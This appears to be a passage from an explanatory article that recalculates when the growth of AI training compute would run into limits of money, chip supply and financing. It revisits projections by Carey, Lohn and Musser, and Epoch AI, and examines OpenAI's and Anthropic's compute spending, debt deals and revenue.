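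The projected costs are so large mainly because of the short doubling time, and the assumption of a constant compute price adds little. When Lohn and Musser let the compute a dollar buys double every four years, the date when one training run would cost as much as US GDP moved only from June to November 2026. Doubling every two years moved it to May 2027. Slower growth in compute would have delayed it far more. If a run had cost $1.65 million in May 2020 and compute had doubled every six months at a constant price, the cost of a run would not have reached US GDP until about 2032.

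Lohn and Musser defended the fast rate by writing that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. But by their own figures, compute grew 600,000-fold between those two systems, or about 19 doublings. That would take five and a half years at 3.4 months each, but it took more than seven and a half, an average doubling time of 4.8 months. They also placed their line far below one drawn through AlphaGo Zero, which would have reached about 54 million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Using that line would have made all their dates about 20 months earlier, a bigger shift than any of their price assumptions causes.

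The Apollo benchmark contains another error. Lohn and Musser put the programme's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, but it peaked at about 0.4%. They probably used Apollo's share of federal spending, which was about 2.2% at the peak. Using 0.4% of GDP lowers the benchmark to about $80 billion, which the trend reaches in February 2024.

They also calculated when the trend would run out of chips. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted three years. By December 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would need all of those chips for three years without a break. The 35 million figure is rough, and they said it was probably much too high, but a tenfold error would move the date by only a year. They added that the price per computation might rise if demand outran supply. Carey's formula allows for this, but he did not consider it.

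Lohn and Musser thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably managing the traffic between the many chips training one network, rather than money or the supply of chips. They estimated that a network 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million, and that a 100-trillion-parameter network would cost over $2 billion. Those sums were easily affordable, but they concluded that progress would come to depend more on algorithms and skilled researchers than on buying compute, and advised the American government to invest accordingly. Their calculation does not fully support this advice, because it shows only that a 3.4-month doubling could not last. GPT-4, which appeared 14 months after their paper, used about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, more than 60 times as much as GPT-3.

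### Six-month doublings and a longer window

The same year, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* repeated Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months, the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had just measured across a much larger set of systems. It has three scenarios, which differ in how fast compute gets cheaper and in how much specialised chips help:

| Scenario | Time for price to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | How long the trend lasts | Weight |
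|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | about 18 years | 5% |

These periods all imply a spending limit about 14,000 times the starting cost. Carey's limit was 20,000 times his starting cost for a government and 2,000 times for a company, so the scenarios assume a budget close to a government's. With Carey's company ratio, the period under slowly falling prices would be 6.4 years instead of eight.

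Epoch AI's window is longer because it assumes that compute doubles more slowly. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, its bearish scenario would last only 4.2 years. The price of compute also matters more at the slower rate. In Lohn and Musser's calculation, a rapid fall in prices delays the end of the trend by less than a year. In Epoch AI's, going from the slowest fall to the fastest adds about four years, even before accounting for specialised chips.

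After the trend ends, projected growth slows towards a doubling every 20 months, the pace before deep learning. Epoch AI describes the fast trend's weight as one half on the date the trend ends, but the printed formula gives 0.61 and reaches one half only after about 18% more time. Fast growth therefore lasts somewhat longer than the scenarios suggest.

Epoch AI projected about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025, with a range up to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10^26, about six times the central figure and well above the range. The projection looks less plausible in later years because of the spending it would require. Without any progress in algorithms, it passes the median of Cotra's compute requirements, about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, in August 2046. At the price Cotra forecast for that year, such a run would cost more than $100 trillion. Epoch AI did not forecast costs, and warned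 that compute would probably grow more slowly than the old 20-month pace once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

### How long laboratories can outgrow the chip supply

By 2026 the largest laboratories were buying so much compute that the world's chip supply was a nearer limit than any government's budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay published in May 2026, calculates how long the labs' compute can keep growing faster than that supply.

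The essay measures computing power in H100-equivalents, multiples of a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI converts these into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fourfold rise each year. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation, and the five best-equipped developers less than half.

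As long as others hold most of the chips, a laboratory can grow faster than the world does by taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates this with two laboratories that start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles after 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8, so the essay's claim of about 80% "within five years" is right. Starting from May 2026, it would reach 80% in early 2031. If the five largest developers together held 45% and all grew this fast, they would reach 80% in two years.

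The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. Li later estimated, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's total compute had grown 2.6-fold over the previous year instead of threefold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the two laboratories would reach 80% after 3.2 years, in mid-2029. If the laboratories also slowed to threefold growth a year, they would need nearly ten years.

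Epoch AI argues that once the leading laboratories hold most of the chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadruples its own. Annual chip purchases would then have to quadruple too. Epoch AI concludes that capital expenditure would have to more than double every year, which understates the growth its own figures imply. If a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI supposes for 2027, spending would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, nearly all of American GDP. Even doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

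For a short time, spending has grown at roughly the required pace. The five largest buyers spent 118% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's newsletter article *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect them to spend "well north of $1 trillion" in 2027, up from more than $800 billion in 2026. That could mean growth of only about 25%, far short of doubling.

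### A laboratory's yearly bill

Carey's formula can also take a laboratory's spending directly. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) gives the same figure. If the bill keeps tripling and the limit is 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, the time remaining is

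log(300 / 50) / log(3) = 1.6 years

The price of compute is not needed in this calculation because the growth rate is already in dollars. The cost would be $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028, so it would pass 1% of GDP around the beginning of 2028.

Anthropic started later than OpenAI and is growing faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. It gives Anthropic's compute bill as $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The quarterly figure agrees with Anthropic's IPO filings. *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026) reports that the company's compute costs over nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent in the first half leaves $9.8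 billion for the third quarter. If Anthropic's bill keeps quadrupling each year, it would also pass $300 billion around the beginning of 2028.

Any one training run is only part of total spending, so these dates are not the dates of a $300 billion run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent in the first half of the year. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, free access cost at most $640 million, and training, research and the company's own use of its models cost at least $5.93 billion. That last sum is 12 times the estimated cost of Grok 4.

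If the cost of a single training run grows 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will reach $300 billion in the second half of 2030. By then OpenAI's yearly compute bill, if it keeps tripling, would be about $4 trillion, or 13% of today's GDP. The yearly bill would therefore reach any plausible limit years before the cost of a single run did. A company that had to stop increasing its bill could then enlarge its biggest run only by taking compute away from research or customers.

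The table sets the main versions side by side. The rows for Grok 4 and OpenAI's bill are calculated here from the published figures.

| Calculation | What grows, and how fast | Price of compute | Limit | When growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, government, corrected | One run's compute, doubling every 3.5 months | Falls tenfold in 4 to 12 years | $200 billion | January 2023 to January 2024 |
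| Lohn and Musser | One run's compute, doubling every 3.4 months | Constant | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Epoch AI, 2022, bearish | One run's compute, doubling every 6 months | Falls tenfold in 12 years | About 14,000 times the starting cost | About 2030 |
| One run, from Grok 4 | One run's cost, 3.5-fold a year | Included in the cost | $300 billion | Second half of 2030 |
| OpenAI's bill | All its compute spending, threefold a year | Included in the cost | $300 billion | Early 2028 |
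| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Two laboratories' compute, fourfold a year | Not used | 80% of the world's AI compute | Early 2031 |

Compute may not get cheaper in the near term. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% during 2026. Lohn and Musser had feared a similar rise during an earlier shortage. When demand exceeded its supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). While prices rise, part of a laboratory's spending growth buys no additional compute.

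### Whether lenders will pay

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can pay for this growth out of profits, so their limit depends on what investors will lend. In November 2025, while earning less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the project. Investors had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

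About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected part and wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. The gap between these rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

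The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, which the company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the limit on the growth of the leading laboratories' compute in the near term. The companies behind the TPU deal describe it as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt as these first deals, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $900 billion.

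The case shows that lenders will fund a laboratory when a richer company backs its debt. Only about 9% of the debt had no such backing. Broadcom and Google could do this for one buildout of $50 billion, but repeating it for $900 billion would add a large obligation for companies that also have to pay for their own data centres. The spending limit therefore depends partly on the guarantors' credit, and Google's capital expenditure already exceeds the cash its business brings in.

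Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and sought another $30 billion in the autumn. It cut the target to $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, then raised less than half its original target, according to *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) on the Czech business site CzechCrunch. Anthropic, meanwhile, hoped to raise up to $100 billion from its share sale. Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to place Anthropic's debt just below investment grade, which would make borrowing without a guarantor more expensive.

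Some in the industry hold the opposite view to Epoch AI's. An article in The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, called capital, "not compute", the main bottleneck. It cited a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which would need nearly $7 trillion. Chip-rental companies borrow heavily to buy their chips, so they would feel a shortage of capital before Anthropic did. Both views could be true if money is available to the strongest borrowers but scarce for others.

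### Revenue and better algorithms

The usual reply to these calculations is that the limit rises as AI revenue grows. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). This tripling matches the growth of its compute bill, so a limit set at a fixed multiple of revenue would rise as fast as the bill. But the bill is larger than the revenue, so the gap between them also triples, and investors have to fill it.

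Anthropic is a better example for the optimists. Its revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold. Each dollar of compute brought in $0.40 of revenue at the start of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter because the compute bill grew faster than revenue. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year and keep pace with the bill.

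Anthropic has to keep growing to meet its spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, according to Hindustan Times, with $70 billion due within 12 months. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, it would total $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the amount due. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it would not fail immediately. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that it needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its commitments, and acknowledges that demand for its products might be close to saturation.

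Better algorithms could raise spending even though they make each model cheaper. In early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention. It was built on an earlier, strong DeepSeek model trained with about a tenth of the usual compute, and many commentators predicted lower demand for chips. An Epoch AI essay argued that demand would rise instead. When an improved method also works at the largest scale, a training run of any given size produces a better model, which justifies spending more on it. Cheaper AI can also replace other things that firms buy, above all human labour.

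Whether total spending rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, the share of income buyers spend on AI rises as AI gets cheaper. The evidence from computers is mixed. Their share of American GDP grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash, although computing kept getting cheaper.

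The essay's author expected AI to escape that pattern if it could do most people's work, because firms would then be willing to spend as much on compute as they now pay in wages. Wages are about 60% of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% at the time, so spending could rise 100-fold. At threefold growth a year, that would take 4.2 years, so even complete automation would delay the end of the trend by only a few years unless the economy itself grew very fast. Some of that increase has already happened. The capital expenditure of the five largest buyers, which also includes warehouses and foreign sites, was 2.3% of GDP over the first nine months of 2026. That leaves room for a further rise of about 26-fold, or three years of tripling.

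### Progress after spending slows

Forecasters who accept that spending growth must slow disagree about how much this would matter. Epoch AI suggested in May 2026 that slower growth in the leading laboratories' compute could slow both their models' improvement and their revenue growth, but saw no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Even if capital expenditure stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

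The world's stock of AI compute can keep growing after capital expenditure levels off, but more slowly. Suppose the stock triples in one year and expenditure then stays flat, while each dollar buys 30% more compute every year and no chips wear out. The stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

The effect of slower spending growth on AI models depends on how much of their progress comes from spending. In Crox's figures, effective compute grows by about 1.08 factors of ten a year, of which spending provides 0.40. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow nearly fivefold a year instead of 12-fold. With his more cautious estimate of algorithmic progress, annual growth would fall from sixfold to about 2.4-fold. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, since laboratories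 use much of their compute to test new ones.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumed in a 2024 forecast that private companies' budgets would limit growth (CNAS, 2024). It still projected that by the end of the decade developers might train models with up to 1,000 times the hardware compute of GPT-4 without government money. Reaching that level by the end of 2029 would require compute to grow only about 2.3-fold a year after Grok 4, less than half the recent rate. With better algorithms included, the projection is a million times GPT-4's effective compute.

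The Epoch AI essay of early 2025 predicted no such slowdown before 2030. It cited research by its author's colleagues, which found that chips and other physical inputs could support the historical rate of growth until at least then if investors were willing to pay. The essay predicted that compute and algorithms would make enough new uses possible to keep investors willing. It acknowledged that if deep learning stalled at the level of chatbots, better algorithms would only make chatbots cheaper, and spending on compute would fall.
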